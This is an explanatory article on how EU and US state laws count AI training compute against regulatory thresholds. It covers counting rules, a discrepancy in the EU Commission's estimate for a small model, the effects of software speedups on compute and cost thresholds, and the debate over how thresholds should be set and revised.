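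The reference to integers covers training in integer formats, which a threshold written only in floating-point operations might not count. A developer could in principle train this way, but the concern is mostly theoretical so far because FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are all floating-point formats.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. None of the main amendments listed by the law firm Steptoe changes the compute threshold. The United States has no equivalent federal threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a federal executive order on frontier models left it to the director of the National Security Agency to set the figure.

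### How the Commission counts operations

Developers may use any method to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe both the hardware formula and a count based on the model's architecture, such as 6*ND* for large dense language models.

The 30% is relative to the reported figure, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. For any report between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Even assuming 40% utilization for a run that achieves 54% exceeds the 30% margin, because the true value is then 35% above the reported one. Developers can avoid this error by measuring their own throughput.

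The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the hardware formula has to use the peak for the format the chips ran in. If a developer measured 28% utilization against a GB200's 4-bit peak but multiplied it by the BF16 peak, the result would be a quarter of the true count.

Recomputed activations don't count toward the threshold, so the right utilization figure is MFU, not HFU. If a developer used HFU for a run with full recomputation, the true count would be 25% below the reported one, which is still just inside the permitted margin.

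The total for the 10²⁵ threshold must include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Compute used for exploratory research, evaluations and training a teacher model for distillation does not count. The total for the 10²³ threshold includes only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters.

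The guidelines limit the architecture formula to "some dense" models. They define its parameter count as the total, so the formula would overstate the compute used to train a sparse model such as Beam. Using all 501 billion of Beam's parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, seven times the EU threshold. Using only the 23.4 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold.

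A footnote in the guidelines also appears to contain a mistake. It treats attention as negligible if a model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of its sequence length, a condition that practically every language model meets. It should instead compare one-twelfth of the sequence length with the width of the layers, because attention's share of the operations depends on width. A narrow model trained on long texts can easily fail this test.

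### A small model on both sides of the line

The guidelines' annex estimates training compute for eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, partly to justify the 10²³ threshold. Model H, a language model, took 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which the annex gives as 6.5 × 10²³.

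This compute figure is hard to reconcile with the model's size. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. That is three times the largest dataset given for the other seven models, which is 36 trillion tokens.

The description resembles Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with about 1.23 billion parameters, reportedly trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The Commission has not confirmed the match. If it is correct, the architecture formula gives

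6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is a tenth of the Commission's figure, so the two estimates can't both be accurate to within 30%. It is also below 10²³, while the Commission's figure is above it.

Attention explains little of the gap, since with 16 layers of width 2,048 and sequences of 8,192 tokens it adds about 22% to the training operations per token. Distillation could explain more. Meta reportedly trained the model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, and the 370,000 hours might include running those larger models. A teacher with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations to process one token, more than twice what training the student on that token takes.

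| Work assumed to fill the 370,000 hours | Operations (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Training, six operations per parameter per token | 6.6 × 10²² | 5% |
| The same, plus attention | 8.1 × 10²² | 6% |
| The same, plus an 8-billion-parameter teacher reading every token | 2.3 × 10²³ | 17% |
| The Commission's assumption | 6.6 × 10²³ | 50% |

A teacher with 70 billion parameters could not have processed the whole dataset in those hours, because that alone would have taken 96% of the chips' peak capacity. The most likely explanation is some combination of low utilization and work other than training the final model, but in any case 50% looks far too high.

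It is unclear whether the operations used to run a teacher during a student's training count toward the threshold of 10²³ operations. The guidelines exclude the compute used to *train* the teacher, but running it arguably contributes directly to the student's parameter updates. If those operations count, Model H could be above the threshold after all. Even if it is below, the Commission can still treat it as general-purpose if it is exceptionally capable for its compute.

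The error would have little effect on the Commission's choice of threshold. Model H would move from the highest of the eight estimates to the lowest, but the median would fall only from 1.55 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The annex's other hardware estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. It puts Model B, an image generator, at 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP assuming 50% utilization, but utilization below 46% would put the model under the 10²³ threshold.

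### What a 1.5-fold speedup changes

Suppose a developer trains on H100s at 40% utilization and pays $1.42 per chip-hour, the price SemiAnalysis assumed for its 2024 benchmarks. New software then makes training 1.5 times as fast.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours before | 7.0 million | 70 million |
| H100-hours after | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| Cost before | $10.0 million | $100 million |
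| Cost after | $6.6 million | $66 million |
| Days on 10,000 H100s before | 29 | 292 |
| Days on 10,000 H100s after | 19.5 | 195 |

A 1.5× speedup cuts the cost of reaching either threshold by a third. A developer with a fixed budget can perform 50% more operations, and might cross a threshold without planning to. A reservation of 5 million H100-hours provides 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the speedup and 1.07 × 10²⁵ after it. A developer near a threshold should therefore budget in operations as well as chip-hours.

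Software speedups make compute thresholds slightly less selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore roughly halves the count. If the same relationship holds just below 10²⁵, a 1.5-fold increase in every developer's training compute would put about 13% more models above the 10²⁵ threshold.

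Growth in the number and speed of chips matters far more than kernel improvements. At Epoch AI's trend of 4.17 times a year, training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of 1.5 in about 3.4 months, and only about 7% of that growth comes from rising utilization. If kernels stopped improving, developers would cross the thresholds only slightly later.

California's law also limits the effect on small companies. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that reached 10²⁶ operations through better software would mainly have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents.

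### Thresholds in dollars and chip-hours

Software speedups have the opposite effect on cost thresholds. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute also cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis. At 40% utilization and $1.42 per hour, 10²⁶ operations would have cost almost exactly $100 million. After a 1.5-fold speedup, the same money would have bought 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would no longer have covered models trained with between 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

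New York's original RAISE Act had a similar problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes two spending tests, one of $100 million on compute in total and another of $5 million on distilling an existing frontier model. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the speedup and 7.5 × 10²⁴ after it. Lawmakers later replaced New York's definition of covered models with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's definition handles software speedups better because it counts operations, and that count doesn't depend on how efficiently a developer spends money.

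Regulators who monitor hardware face the same difficulty. If they knew that a company ran 10,000 GB200s for 90 days, they still wouldn't know whether the training run crossed the US state thresholds. The chips would have performed 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the BF16 peak, which is below the thresholds, but 2.2 × 10²⁶ at the speed NVIDIA reached with 4-bit training of Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above them. Regulators couldn't tell from electricity records which speed the company had reached.

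An assumed utilization can also be too high. At 40%, the hardware estimate would wrongly put Beam's pretraining just over the EU threshold. A regulator can use chip-hours to decide whom to question, but should ask for measured throughput before deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold.

Software speedups also help developers who want to avoid attention. A 1.5-fold speedup lets 1,000 chips do the work of 1,500, so a cluster too small for regulators to monitor can train a larger model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that hardware and software progress will erode many forms of compute governance by reducing the hardware needed for a given capability.

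### Should a 4-bit operation count for less?

Counting low-precision and BF16 operations equally slightly overstates how much a model learns from a low-precision run. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, 4-bit training needed about 1.45 times the compute to reach the same loss as BF16. At that ratio, a 4-bit run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP crosses the EU threshold even though it is equivalent to only about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16.

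One remedy would be to weight each operation by its bit length. US export controls on AI chips do this by multiplying peak operations per second by bit length. The H100's 989.5 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 both come to about 15,800, so a chip maker gains nothing by quoting a different format.

For trained models, this weighting would overcorrect. If a BF16 operation counts as one, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter. A run with 80% of its operations in 4-bit and the rest in BF16 would have an average weight of

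0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40.

The developer could then perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations before reaching a weighted total of 10²⁵. Given the quality loss above, the model would match a BF16 model trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bit weighting would therefore exempt some models that equal counting correctly covers and give developers a new reason to switch to 4-bit training.

Weights based on measured quality would be fairer, but they would vary with the model and the training recipe. Regulators would also have to rely on measurements from developers, who benefit from reporting a large quality loss. Equal counting is simpler and errs on the side of caution, so it seems the better rule unless number formats become much coarser.

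### Critics and defenders of compute thresholds

The strongest criticisms of compute thresholds concern better algorithms and the use of models after training. Kernels affect both only indirectly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail.

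A developer can gain capability without crossing a training threshold by letting a model generate more reasoning before it answers, distilling a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of its pretraining compute. Under the EU's counting rules, the compute used to train the larger model in distillation doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds places duties on inference, the use of a model after training. Faster kernels can also make inference cheaper, but a training threshold would not count inference compute even if kernels never improved.

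The counterargument is that training compute is a practical first filter. Erben and colleagues note that developers can estimate it before training begins and that outsiders can check it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), accept that compute thresholds are imperfect and insufficient on their own. They regard capability thresholds as a supplement and think it is misguided to debate which of the two is better.

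These positions are closer than they first appear, because Hooker objects mainly to fixed numbers, and Heim and Koessler also want research on how to update them. They still disagree about how much harm an outdated threshold does. If crossing the threshold only leads to further tests, including a few harmless models does little harm, but missing a dangerous small model could do a great deal. Hooker's criticism is therefore most persuasive when a law has no other way to cover models below the threshold. The EU can designate such models individually. California's law provides no comparable power, although the state's legislators acknowledge that smaller developers' models may become dangerous.

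Software speedups add little to the case against thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the low estimate is far larger than the annual rise in utilization, which is a factor of 1.1.

### Which way should a threshold move?

How software speedups affect a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose a legislator wanted to keep covering every model as capable as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed fell to a third of the previous year's level each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by 2026. If it fell 60-fold each year, the threshold would have to fall to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly what nanochat used to match GPT-2, so the 60-fold estimate can't have held for all three years.

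A threshold meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise instead. At a growth rate of 4.17 times a year, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 corresponds to 7.3 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Rising utilization contributes a factor of only about 1.3 to that 73-fold increase. In the first case, kernel improvements require no adjustment.

Erben and colleagues favour the frontier approach and suggest covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way is to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run. A speedup available to everyone would then leave the set of covered models almost unchanged, because the threshold would rise with the runs. A speedup that only the leading company had would raise the threshold for everyone else and could exempt a competitor whose model had not changed.

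A relative threshold also requires a reliable estimate of the compute used in the largest training run, which its developer may keep secret. Other developers couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply to them. And a model dangerous enough to regulate this year could fall out of scope once larger models were trained, even though it would be no less dangerous.

Effective compute is another possible measure, and Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising. But to calculate it, a regulator would have to choose a rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ too much to support a legal threshold.

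Capability tests avoid this problem, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss unknown failure modes. A full evaluation also has to wait for a model to test, and by then the developer has used most of the compute. Using compute to select models for testing, and the results to decide on further duties, would make errors around the threshold less serious.

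Whatever the threshold, regulators must be able to check developers' figures. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware and architecture estimates, the check that exposed the problem with Model H. A developer could report chip-hours, number format and measured tokens per second per chip alongside the model's active parameters and total tokens. A tenfold disagreement between the two estimates would then be obvious. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November that urges the EU to develop its own ability to verify compute claims, because the strictest duties it imposes depend on what developers declare.

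### Revising the numbers

EU and Californian law already provide for periodic revision of their compute thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. A kernel speedup alone seems a weak reason to change the threshold, since it doesn't alter what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do.

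California's process is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power, according to a California Assembly analysis. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. An operation count helps developers tell in advance, but outsiders would still need to know the utilization to verify it.

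The EU has been discussing the review for well over a year. Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

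The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a new threshold.
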